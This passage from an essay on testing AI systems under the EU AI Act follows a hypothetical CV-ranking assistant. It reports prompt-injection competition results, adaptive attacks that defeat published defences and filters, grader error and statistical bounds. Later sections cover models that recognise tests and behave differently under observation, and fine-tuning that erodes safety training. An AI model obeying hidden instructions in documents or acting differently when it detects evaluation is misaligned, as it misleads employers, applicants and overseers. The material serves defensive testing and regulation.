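Article 5(1a) doesn't contain a number either, and "sufficiently reduce" is open to interpretation. Such a rule is also easier to write for one kind of forbidden output, which a tester can usually recognise on sight, than for everything that can go wrong in eight areas of use. Still, legislators managed to describe the attacker and the required outcome in general terms.

### Whether one threshold could fit every use

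Those who favour general standards have a good reason not to set a single pass mark, because the same failure rate can do very different harm in different systems. If a hidden instruction fools a hiring tool once in a hundred attempts, an applicant may lose an interview, but a patient may die if an adversarial input misleads a surgical robot equally often. A single limit would either be too lax for surgery or risk keeping useful hiring software off the market. prEN 18282 makes the related point in its introduction that the effectiveness of security measures depends on the data, the model, the scale of the system and the environment it works in.

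The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house scientific service, also prefers a small number of requirements for all sectors, with special rules only where strictly necessary, but it wants the general requirements to be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" for specific uses. *Lost in Vagueness* considers it hardly feasible to do both. Tamponi and colleagues accept that general standards are efficient to write and maintain, but expect them to become too generic where requirements vary as much as they do for robustness.

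They propose several layers of standards instead. General standards would define principles and terms, and standards for each domain would list the relevant disturbances and connect them with tests. The European standards organisations would also maintain a repository of benchmarks and recommended methods, where providers could propose new methods and share their experience between official updates. This system would help a hiring company more than another definition of robustness. However, building it for all the high-risk areas would take years, and applicants could also easily read the list of tested attacks.

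The argument against a universal pass mark is convincing, but it doesn't apply to how providers test. Even a short clause in a standard could require every provider to include attacks written for its own system, state how much time and knowledge the testers had, report how many attempts they made, and explain the harm that the remaining failures would cause. The surgical robot and the hiring tool could then have different pass marks, and an outsider could still judge whether each provider had tried seriously to break its own product.

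## Running an adversarial test: attack strength, sample size and scoring

Neither the law nor the draft standards specify how hard a provider must try to break its own system, so the maker of the recruitment assistant has to decide this before testing begins. It must choose which behaviour the system must maintain under attack, who the attacker is and what they know, how many attempts they get, which attacks to run, how to recognise a failure, and what result passes. Any of these choices can turn a fail into a pass, even if the software stays the same.

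### Which behaviour has to hold

The assistant is meant to ignore instructions in a CV. To measure this, a tester can submit two copies of a CV, one with hidden instructions and one without, and count a failure whenever the hidden instructions raise the score by more than five points. Language models often score the same input slightly differently each time, so the tester should first score the clean copy several times. If those scores vary by six points, a five-point limit will produce failures that the hidden instructions did not cause.

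The definition of a failure can halve the reported rate. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week public competition in which people tried to manipulate AI agents, language models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. In most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, but only about half of those also met the condition on the final answer, so its published failure rate is 8.5 per cent. A recruiter who reads only the assistant's ranking would miss a suspicious explanation anyway, so the provider should count every manipulated score as a failure.

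Testers should attack the finished product with the settings that employers will get, partly because further training can weaken a model's safeguards. Even specialists make mistakes about settings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 corrects earlier test figures because the security company Gray Swan had labelled some runs "without thinking" when the models had reasoned step by step before answering.

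In a weak test report, the provider writes that the assistant "resists prompt injection" without stating what score change counts as a failure or which version it tested.

### Who the attacker is and what they know

An employment agency with its own employer account can see the score of every CV it uploads, so it knows more than an ordinary applicant. Knowing how a defence works also helps an attacker. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports an automated attack on MELON, a defence that runs the model a second time on a harmless task and raises an alarm if it takes the same actions again. The attack succeeded in 76 per cent of cases without knowledge of the defence and 95 per cent with it. A provider therefore gains a little by keeping its defence secret, but loses that advantage as soon as an employee or customer describes the defence to someone else.

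Attackers in Dziemian and colleagues' competition could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action to trigger, but they could not continue the attack over several turns. Because these conditions were generous, the organisers treat their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to single-turn attacks, not as an estimate of how often attacks succeed in practice. It is sensible for a provider to test under generous conditions too, because most applicants are poorly informed but can copy a template from someone who knows more.

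The route of the attack also matters. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 per cent of direct prompt injections but 3.77 per cent of indirect ones, about 75 times as often. Some of that gap may come from other differences between the attacks. Still, the indirect rate is the relevant one for hiring software, because applicants put their instructions in a document.

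If a provider's report describes the tester only as "an external attacker", a reader can't tell whether that person saw any scores, knew about the filter or could try again.

### How many attempts the attacker gets

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Even if p is only 0.5 per cent, the chance over 200 attempts is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63 per cent. An agency could make 200 attempts in an afternoon by uploading different versions of a CV to its own account. An employer receiving three hidden-text CVs per vacancy would reach 200 after 67 vacancies.

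Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can be very inaccurate. VentureBeat reports that single attempts against Claude Opus 4.6, working in a graphical interface without extra safeguards, succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and that the breach rate reached 78.6 per cent by the 200th attempt. If attempts were independent, the rate would have reached that level after eight attempts, and a breach would have been practically certain by the 200th. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts against the same model succeeded.

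Anthropic's system card shows the same pattern. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Against Claude Sonnet 5 with step-by-step reasoning switched off, 0.3 per cent of attempts succeeded. If those successes had been spread at random, about 18 scenarios would have had at least one. Only seven did, so the successes were clustered in a few scenarios.

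When failures cluster in certain scenarios, the overall failure rate overstates the risk in the scenarios that hold and understates it in the others. Once an applicant has found a hidden sentence that works on the assistant, it may work nearly every time for the next person who uses it, rather than once in 200 attempts. A provider should therefore report the share of attempts that succeeded, the share of scenarios that failed at least once, and the number of attempts in each scenario.

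A provider can hide a weak test design by publishing only the single-attempt success rate or by leaving "attempt" undefined. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier Gray Swan competition in which participants made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times. That is a success rate of about 3.4 per cent per attempt, while the organisers' average per user session is 12.7 per cent.

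### Why a list of known attacks overstates safety

A fixed list of attacks takes little effort to run and is easy to repeat, so it is useful for checking that an update hasn't brought back an old fault. But developers train their models on published attacks and build filters to catch them, so a good score may show only that the system recognises those examples. Attackers try something else when an attack fails. Testers can do the same by using an adaptive attack, which they design or adjust for the particular defence.

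Nasr and colleagues measured how much the choice of attack matters for 12 published defences. They kept the tests from the original papers where they could, but replaced the old attacks with their own. Some of their automated attacks used the model's internal calculations, some trained an attacking model by rewarding it for success, and some generated many variants and kept the most promising. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. They checked every successful attack by hand to make sure none had counted as a success only because of a flaw in the scoring.

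The failure rates originally reported for most of the 12 defences were near zero. Under adaptive attack, most of the defences failed more than 90 per cent of the time. Two of them make the user's request stand out, one by marking the trusted text and the other by repeating the request at the end. Their failure rate rose from as low as 1 per cent on a fixed list of attacks to more than 95 per cent. The failure rate of a model trained on examples of attacks rose from 2 to 96 per cent. The most resistant of four filters let through 71 per cent of attacks. On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded in every scenario.

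Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power and did not try to measure how few resources someone would need to break each defence. Their results therefore show that the defences can fail, but not that a typical applicant could defeat them. Nasr and colleagues also accept that filters stop unsophisticated attacks, which may be most of the attacks a hiring tool receives today. A provider could fairly use a fixed list of attacks to estimate how well its product handles copied templates, as long as it doesn't present the result as resistance to attack in general.

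In the 2025 public competition, almost 2,000 participants attacked 22 models in 44 scenarios and eventually broke every model on every target behaviour. The organisers then selected 4,700 strong attacks and ran them on 19 models. One attack per behaviour succeeded on 20 to 60 per cent of behaviours, and ten attacks succeeded on close to 100 per cent for most models.

Some newer models did much better. In the 2026 competition described by Dziemian and colleagues, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Opus 4.5, at least one attack succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios.

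The organisers also tested whether attacks that had succeeded on one model worked on the others. The 44 attacks in their sample that had broken Opus 4.5 worked between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on every other model in the competition. None of the sampled attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, worked on Opus 4.5. The difficulty of a fixed list of attacks therefore depends on which model its writers practised on. If people wrote the assistant's 40 templates to fool an older model, a strong new model might resist all of them and still fail against the first attack that someone writes for it.

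*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks on models released in 2026. The tests covered 7,826 harmful requests that a user might make, not instructions hidden in documents. Six fixed templates succeeded in 0.17 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04 per cent against Claude Fable 5. An attacking model that revised its prompts in response to the answers succeeded on 8.5 per cent of requests against Opus 4.8 and 5.0 per cent against Fable 5. The fixed and adaptive rates are not quite comparable, because a whole adaptive search counted as one attempt. But even if each of the 80 template successes against Opus 4.8 had involved a different request, the templates would have succeeded on only about 1 per cent of requests.

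Adaptive attacks also differ in strength. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 first with a fixed set of attacks, then with Shade, and then with a version of Shade that Gray Swan had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. These are the results without Anthropic's additional filters against prompt injection:

| Test | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 | What the percentage measures |
|---|---|---|---|
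| 1,804 known attacks in 37 scenarios | 4.8% | 1.0% | Chance of at least one success in 15 attempts |
| Shade in 40 coding scenarios | 2.68% | 9.26% | Share of attempts that succeeded |
| Stronger Shade in the same scenarios | 90.93% | 56.87% | Share of attempts that succeeded |

Anthropic calls the conditions of the last test highly permissive, because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios it used for the test. The additional filters cut Fable 5.1's failure rate from 56.87 to 12.80 per cent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 on 9 November, but for any version, the failure rate depends on the attacker as well as the system. An attacker trained for longer raised the rate for Opus 5 more than thirtyfold.

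An inspector can often spot a weak choice of attacks from their dates. If every attack in the report is older than the defence, none of them was designed to get around it.

### How testers score failures

Testers who run thousands of attacks usually use another language model to grade whether each one succeeded, and different graders give different results. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for hidden instructions, counted 19.6 per cent of attacks as successful when a language model graded them and 15.4 per cent with a rule-based check. Franco had five leading models grade the same 6,840 attempts. The strictest grader of harm classified 66.5 per cent of the answers as harmful and the most lenient 20.0 per cent, so a provider could cut its measured failure rate by more than two thirds by choosing a different grader.

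Franco counted an attempt as a success only if at least four of the five graders agreed. This removes many false alarms, but the five graders saw only attempts that a faster grader had already flagged, so any success the faster grader missed was not counted.

A provider can correct for such errors if it knows how often they occur. Suppose the grader misses a fifth of real failures and flags 24 of 1,000 attempts. If it raises no false alarms, the 24 are four fifths of the real total, and the best estimate is 24 ÷ 0.8 = 30 failures. If it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the attempts that the system resisted, the correction has to account for both errors:

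true failure rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.024 − 0.01) ÷ (0.8 − 0.01), or about 1.8 per cent, which is 18 failures instead of 30.

To learn these error rates, people have to re-grade some of the attempts that the grader passed as well as those it flagged. In the example without false alarms, the 976 unflagged attempts contain six missed failures, so a reviewer who read 100 of them at random would probably find one at most. Mixing known failures into the grader's work and counting how many it misses is more efficient, but the correction still assumes that the grader does equally well on new attacks. Nasr and colleagues warn that graders are themselves machine-learning models, which an attacker's text can fool.

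The recruitment assistant's provider can avoid much of this, because simple software can compare the scores of two copies of a CV. The provider still needs people or a model to judge whether a written explanation penalises an applicant for their age. If the provider reports using "automated evaluation" without giving its error rate, the failure count could be much too high or much too low.

### How many trials, and what result passes

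A system that passes 300 trials may still fail sometimes. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually take the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent, which is close to 3/n, as the upper limit on the failure rate. After 300 trials without a failure, the provider can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. Showing that it is below 0.1 per cent requires about 3,000 trials without a failure.

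| Test result | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 2 failures in 40 | 14.9% |
| No failures in 40 | 7.2% |
| 3 failures in 300 | 2.6% |
| No failures in 300 | 1.0% |
| No failures in 3,000 | 0.1% |

The assistant's result of 38 out of 40 is therefore compatible with a true resistance rate of only about 85 per cent. To show with the same confidence that it reaches the 90 per cent pass mark, the engineers would have needed 61 templates with no more than two failures. The bounds are weaker still if the grader misses failures. If it misses a fifth of them, 300 trials with no flagged failures show only that the failure rate is below about 1.25 per cent, and the engineers need about 3,750 such trials to show that it is below 0.1 per cent.

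A provider can run many trials without learning much. Suppose its engineers paste each of ten templates into 30 CVs and see no failures in 300 trials. If a template tends to work on all CVs or on none, those trials provide little more information than ten would. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per template and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar the results for the same template are. With m = 30 and ρ = 0.5, the 300 trials are equivalent to about 19 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 per cent to about 14 per cent.

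The same problem affects Anthropic's test of Fable 5.1 as a browser agent. With the company's strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded in 110 scenarios with ten attempts each. The upper bound on the attack success rate would be about 0.3 per cent if all 1,100 attempts were independent, but 2.7 per cent if the ten attempts in each scenario always had the same outcome.

Neither figure covers attacks written specifically for Fable 5.1, because the testers developed the attacks against the older Claude Opus 4.7. All these bounds assume that future inputs resemble random draws from the same source as the test inputs. That is reasonable for unusual CV layouts but not for attackers, who look for the worst case. If one hidden sentence in a million always worked, 3,000 random trials would almost certainly miss it. Running more trials with weak attacks only gives a more precise estimate of how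 often those attacks succeed.

The acceptance criterion should therefore specify the testers' effort as well as the result. The provider could give three specialists employer accounts and a description of the defences, and let them work for ten days. The assistant would pass if no attack they found raised the score by more than five points on more than one of 50 new CVs. The provider would then be judging the system by the most successful attack on it, as testers of biometric systems already do. These numbers are examples, and the provider would have to justify them by the harm that remains.

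An acceptance criterion is weakest when the report gives only a percentage averaged over all attacks, without stating the number of trials or showing that the criterion was set before testing.

### What certified robustness proves

Formal methods replace trials with a mathematical proof. A system is certifiably robust at an input x, within a distance r, if it makes the same decision for every input x′ within that distance: f(x′) = f(x) whenever ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r. Such a proof also covers attacks within that distance that nobody has thought of.

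Randomised smoothing, a common method for images, adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the most frequent answer. If a share p of the copies get that answer and the noise has standard deviation σ, no change smaller than σ × Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the safe distance is 0.32. If colour values run from 0 to 1, that permits a change of 0.32 to a single value, or of about 0.0008 to every value in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Because testers estimate p from a sample, the guarantee holds only with a stated level of confidence. It also doesn't show that the original answer was correct.

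These proofs do not extend to open-ended text, partly because the number of changed words is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. Adding "not" can reverse a sentence, while rewording a whole paragraph can leave its meaning intact. The applicant also writes the entire CV, so there is no clean original to measure changes against. Finally, a proof needs an exact description of a wrong output. "The tumour label changes" is exact, but nobody has a formula for "the assistant obeyed the applicant" that covers every possible text.

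For some behaviours, a provider can get a firmer guarantee from the product's design. If the assistant processes each CV separately and keeps no memory, it can't include one applicant's data in what it writes about another, whatever the CV contains. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs of this general kind, which restrict what an agent can do and keep untrusted text away from the part that controls its actions. Such designs can't fully protect the score, because the score has to depend on the CV's text.

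### Models that recognise a test

Every test assumes that the system will behave the same way in use. That assumption can fail if a language model detects that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. The measured failure rate could then be too low if the model is more careful under observation, or too high if it is less careful because it treats its actions as having no real consequences.

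Current models are good at spotting tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked them which was which. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each commercial family the newest model did best. Because the researchers asked directly, the scores don't measure how often a model would consider the question unprompted. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models and found that it also distinguishes test prompts from real ones.

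Researchers know much less about how this affects behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which only five of 25 models showed a gap in compliance of more than 1 per cent, and another in which models' stated awareness had little effect on what they did. More worrying evidence comes from Anthropic's behavioural audits, in which a language model scores transcripts with help from tools that read the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43 per cent of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, this changes behaviour.

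*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because so many of the model's outputs stated that it recognised the tests.

These studies mostly concern a model's general conduct, so they don't show how much awareness of being tested would distort a test of hidden text in CVs. The assistant's provider can check this with little effort by running the same attacks twice, once in obviously artificial CVs from "Test Candidate 7" and once in realistic CVs for an ordinary vacancy. If the failure rates differ clearly, the provider should rely on the result from the realistic CVs and report both rates.

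### Why imperfect tests are still worth running

Nasr and colleagues write that no experiment can prove a defence robust. At best, testers try as hard as they can to break it and fail. A provider could reply, with considerable justification, that this sets an impossible standard and that imperfect tests still find faults and show which systems are better.

Evidence is mixed on whether adversarial tests rank models reliably. In the competition described by Dziemian and colleagues, the order of the models stayed largely stable as attempts accumulated, and the main pattern held when the organisers ran a selection of successful attacks on all of them. Running the same tests on successive versions can also show progress. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in Anthropic's coding tests, Opus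 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the weaker attacker and less safe against the stronger one. Franco found Fable 5 more robust overall than its successor, Fable 5.1, although the later tests used a different attacking model, which may explain some of the difference. An employer can therefore use test results to choose between two hiring tools if both faced the same attackers and the gap is large, but a small lead may disappear against a stronger attacker.

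The case for using adversarial tests to find faults is stronger. When a safety filter in Anthropic's product flags a request as possibly helping with cyberattacks, the product passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, about 64 per cent of requests to Fable 5.1 went to Opus 4.8 this way, and they included every successful attack. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The safety filter had sent requests to a model that was easier to manipulate, and a test of Fable 5.1 alone would have missed this. Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact.

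The recruitment assistant's engineers can use their small test in the same way. The two attack templates that succeeded point to a weakness they can fix before launch. They should then give the repaired version to someone who will write new attacks against it.

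## Systems built on another company's model

If an applicant finds a new hidden sentence that fools the recruitment assistant, the assistant's provider can rewrite the prompt, add a filter or strip concealed text from CVs. It can't retrain the language model, which belongs to another company. Yet much of the assistant's resistance to such attacks comes from how the model was trained, because the model has to treat a command inside a CV as part of the applicant's text rather than as an order.

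The AI Act regulates the assistant and the model inside it separately. The assistant is a high-risk system, so its provider must carry out a conformity assessment. The model is a general-purpose AI model, and its developer has other duties but needs neither a conformity assessment nor a CE marking. When the provider signs the declaration of conformity, it takes responsibility for the behaviour of a model that it bought and can only partly inspect.

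This division makes sense because a developer can't test every use of its model, which may write code for one customer and rank applicants for another. The company that chooses the use knows best what harm a failure would cause. But it can assess its product properly only if the developer tells it enough about the model or it can find out the rest by testing.

### What the model's developer owes

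Article 53 requires the developer to keep two sets of documents. The first describes how the developer trained and tested the model and includes the evaluation results. The AI Office and national authorities can ask for this set, but Article 53 gives customers no right to it. The second is for companies that build on the model. According to Osborne Clarke's version of the Act, it must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own obligations.

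Annex XII sets a modest minimum for what the developer must disclose. It includes the tasks the developer intends the model for, the acceptable-use policy, the format and size of inputs, and information about the training data. It does not include the results of attack tests, and the developer may protect its trade secrets. The assistant's provider could argue that it can't show compliance with Article 15 without knowing how the model reacts to instructions in documents, so the developer must supply that information too. This argument fits the purpose of Article 53, but the developer can answer that it has supplied everything Annex XII lists.

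Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training, under a free and open-source licence, along with information on its architecture and use. These developers do not have to produce either set of documents unless the model poses systemic risk.

Article 55 also requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, with adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce systemic risks "at Union level". The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities for this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

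These tests concern large-scale harm. Developers can follow a code of practice, whose safety and security chapter singles out chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A test under this chapter might measure whether a user can trick the model into explaining how to make a nerve agent. Article 55 doesn't require anyone to test whether white text lifts an applicant from fortieth place to third, or makes a credit-scoring tool overlook a debt. If a developer has other reasons to train the model against hidden instructions, that training may well help the assistant, but the developer has no duty to measure how much.

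The code also covers how developers organise this work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses a commitment to allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. A well-run developer probably makes better models, but an inspector examining a hiring tool would learn nothing from this allocation about how the tool assesses CVs.

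Until a harmonised standard exists, a developer may rely on the code to show that it meets its own duties. According to recital 41 of the 2026 amendment, such codes have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity. A customer that builds a hiring tool on the developer's model therefore gets no presumption from the code either.

The Commission has been able to enforce model developers' duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks later, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55 (Mätzler, 2026, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The AI Office has also opened a reporting channel for companies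 that build on models. A hiring-software company could use it if a developer's documentation was not detailed enough.

### What the provider can demand

Article 25 gives the provider of a high-risk system its own claims against suppliers. They differ according to what it bought.

| Provision | When it applies | What the high-risk provider can expect | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 53(1)(b) | It builds on a general-purpose model | Documentation of capabilities and limitations | Open-source models without systemic risk |
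| Article 25(2) | It turns another company's system into a high-risk one, or rebrands or substantially modifies a high-risk system | Documentation, known failure modes, and technical access for testing | The original provider has clearly ruled out conversion into a high-risk system |
| Article 25(4) | It uses a supplied model, system, tool or service in its high-risk system | A written agreement on information, technical access and other help | Open-source tools and components, but not general-purpose models |

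The recruitment assistant's provider rents a model, so it depends mainly on Article 25(4). The 2026 amendment expressly named AI models in that provision and made breaches of Articles 25(2) and 25(4) punishable by fines. The Act's definition of a provider includes developers of general-purpose models, so they can be fined too.

The agreement under Article 25(4) must specify the help the provider needs to "fully comply" with the Act, based on the generally acknowledged state of the art, but the paragraph doesn't list what that help includes. Article 25(2) is more concrete and expressly mentions known failure modes, which would help a tester. A provider negotiating under Article 25(4) could use that list as a model.

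The Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, published *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) with support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft. Schnurr argues that a supplier need only answer such requests when they are tied to a specific duty under the Act, and that a provider can ask for more about a component the more it shapes the system's risk. The assistant's provider should therefore ask for test results on instructions hidden in documents, citing Article 15, because the supplier could easily refuse a request for "all safety data". The provider can also justify asking for more detail about the model, since it produces the score and few components could influence the risk more.

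Disputes over trade secrets are harder to resolve. Article 25(5) protects trade secrets under paragraphs 2 and 3 but doesn't mention paragraph 4. Schnurr notes that a supplier can still point to recital 88, which says that sharing information should not compromise intellectual property or trade secrets. Suppliers may regard performance data as commercially sensitive, even though customers may need it to comply with Article 15. Schnurr suggests that a regulator or trusted third party could check the most sensitive material instead of the customer, but finds no stand-alone legal basis for this in Article 25(4).

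A provider may also have no contract with the developer, because many companies rent models through a cloud service and have an agreement with the host instead. Schnurr proposes that information should then pass along the existing contracts, from developer to host to provider, and that a supplier should have duties only if it has a direct contract concerning the high-risk system. This is more workable than expecting a small hiring company to contract separately with every firm in the chain. But the Act specifies little about the developer's duties to the host, so the host might have nothing useful to pass on.

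The exception in Article 25(2) may exclude many of the cases the rule would otherwise cover. Suppose the company had started from a finished general-purpose chatbot and turned it into a CV ranker. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft guidelines clarify which AI systems are high risk* (2026), a law firm's summary, the Commission's draft takes into account whether a general-purpose system clearly excludes high-risk uses. The chatbot's maker therefore has a reason to write such an exclusion into its terms. If the exclusion is clear enough, the maker also does not have to help the company that ignores it.

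Article 25(4) contains no such exception. Schnurr would let suppliers rule out high-risk use there as well, unless they knew of and accepted the use or had marketed their product for it. Schnurr worries that suppliers may withdraw useful components if the duties seem excessive, and that rules for high-risk systems could spread to the whole software market. Those risks are real, but if most large developers excluded hiring in their standard terms, providers would have to choose between a weaker model with support and a stronger one without it.

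The timing also disadvantages providers. Article 25 starts to apply to hiring tools on 2 December 2027, the same day as the duty to assess them. A company that wants to launch on that day must finish its tests before it can invoke Article 25, so it will have to bargain as an ordinary customer or rely on Article 53, which already applies. The Commission must issue guidelines on Article 25, and the AI Office may publish voluntary contract terms. Both would help small companies most, provided they appear well before the deadline.

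### What developers hand over

Some developers publish more than the minimum. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, for example, includes attack success rates for coding and browser tasks. These figures can help a hiring company choose between models, but the company can't convert them into a failure rate for CV screening, because an attacker there wants a higher score rather than a harmful action on a computer.

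Models that someone has already adapted can come with much less documentation. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) examines fine-tuned models (models trained further on extra examples) from public download sites, deliberately including some whose descriptions carry safety notes and some whose descriptions don't. The selection favours publicly documented models, so it provides little evidence of how bad documentation gets among the rest. A company that downloads one of these models may reuse it without repeating the original developer's safety training, which the paper treats as a supply-chain risk.

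*Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Jankov and Piernot, 2026) argues that the organisation that must explain a decision often doesn't hold the evidence it needs, and uses a hiring filter as one of its examples. The article is an opinion piece and doesn't measure how often this happens, but its argument fits the recruitment assistant well, because the provider must defend a score that another company's model produced.

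### Whether safety behaviour survives fine-tuning

Suppose the assistant's provider fine-tunes its model on 5,000 past CVs and the scores that experienced recruiters gave them. This data is harmless and will probably make the model's scores more accurate, but the model may still lose some of its safety training.

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its safeguards. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes 2024 research in which GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat gave more harmful answers on average after being fine-tuned on Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of harmless everyday instructions. In another experiment, fine-tuning on primary-school maths problems alone weakened Llama-2's safeguards. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites findings that as few as 100 harmless examples can severely degrade safety. Filtering harmful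 content out of the training data doesn't prevent this, because the data contains none.

Those models are now old, and newer ones may hold up better. But *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) cites studies that found the same effect in several model families and in models adapted to biomedicine, finance and law. It also cites a 2025 explanation that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer. If a model has learned to refuse mostly by starting its answer with a refusal, a little extra training on other openings could undo much of its safety training.

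*Safety Direction Adapter* comes closer to the question a provider has to answer, because it compares fine-tuned models with the original models they came from. It uses nine models from the Llama-3.2-1B family and five from the Qwen3-1.7B family. Some were trained for coding or function calling, others were trained on harmful data, and some had their refusals deliberately removed. An average over such a mixed group can't predict the effect of fine-tuning on harmless hiring data. The models are also very small, with under two billion parameters each, so a provider that rents a leading model shouldn't assume the results apply to it.

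This research mainly concerns whether a model refuses harmful requests. A fine-tuned CV ranker might still refuse to explain how to build a bomb and yet follow an instruction hidden in an applicant's CV, or the other way round. The provider therefore has to test the behaviour it cares about, using the same attacks before and after fine-tuning. The title of *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* indicates that fine-tuning can also make evaluation results less consistent, so the provider should fine-tune the model several times with small variations and test each version.

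Schnurr notes that a customer that fine-tunes a general-purpose model may become the provider of the resulting model and take on a provider's legal duties.

### Whether it survives instructions, retrieval and tools

Most providers can change a model's behaviour without training it. They can write instructions for it, let it look up documents as it works (called retrieval), or give it tools such as a browser or an email account. Each addition changes what the model reads or what it can do.

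The tests of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol showed how much a model's failure rate depends on the setting and the route of the attack. The attacks also differed, so the results don't isolate the effect of a tool or a document. They do show that a provider can't assume a failure rate measured in one setting will hold in another.

Retrieval makes the assessment harder still, because the documents can change every day while the model stays the same. If the assistant's provider let it look up applicants' personal websites, an applicant could put the hidden sentence there and submit a clean CV. Tests on uploaded CVs would not cover this. Schnurr adds that models working together can behave in ways that none of them does alone, so someone has to examine the combined system.

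A provider can find where a weakness comes from by running the same attacks first on the bare model, then again after adding its own instructions, retrieval and each tool. If the failure rate jumps when it adds website search, it knows what to redesign. It still needs new attacks for the finished product, because attacks written before a feature existed can't exploit it.

### The evidence for the recruitment assistant

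The assistant's provider can produce a good deal of evidence without help by scoring pairs of CVs, attacking the product through the normal upload form and checking its own software. The evidence it needs from the model's developer depends on the safety behaviour.

| Safety behaviour | Evidence the provider can produce | What it needs from the developer | What neither company holds |
|---|---|---|---|
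| Ignores instructions in a CV | Score changes on paired CVs under new attacks | Known failures with instructions in documents, and which published attacks it used in training | The failure rate against attacks nobody has written yet |
| Scores only on the employer's criteria | Scores for CVs that differ only in signs of sex, age or origin | Known biases and how it tested for them | The effect of every phrase that might hint at age or origin |
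| Keeps applicants' data apart | Design records and logs showing that it sends each CV separately | Whether its service stores or reuses the text it receives | Little, if both companies' designs work as described |
| Alerts the recruiter to concealed text | Detection and false-alarm rates of its own software | Little, unless the model does the detecting | How many real applicants use methods that the software misses |

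The engineers can easily forget to ask the developer whether the model was trained on their templates, though the answer would take only a sentence. If it was, that may be the only reason it resisted them, and the engineers couldn't tell this from the scores.

The provider should also ask whether the developer's service filters requests or passes some to a different model, because such a handover was the weak point in Anthropic's coding tests of Fable 5.1. It needs the developer's permission to attack the model at scale, because thousands of injection attempts from one account could look like misuse. "Technical access" in Article 25(4) can reasonably cover both this permission and a test account.

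If the developer refuses, the provider can test more thoroughly itself, choose another model or give the model less influence over the ranking. The refusal is no excuse, because the Act makes the provider responsible for the whole system. The provider should record in the risk file what it asked for and what it didn't get, so that an inspector can see which conclusions rely on the developer's claims rather than on tests.

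### When the AI Office supervises the whole product

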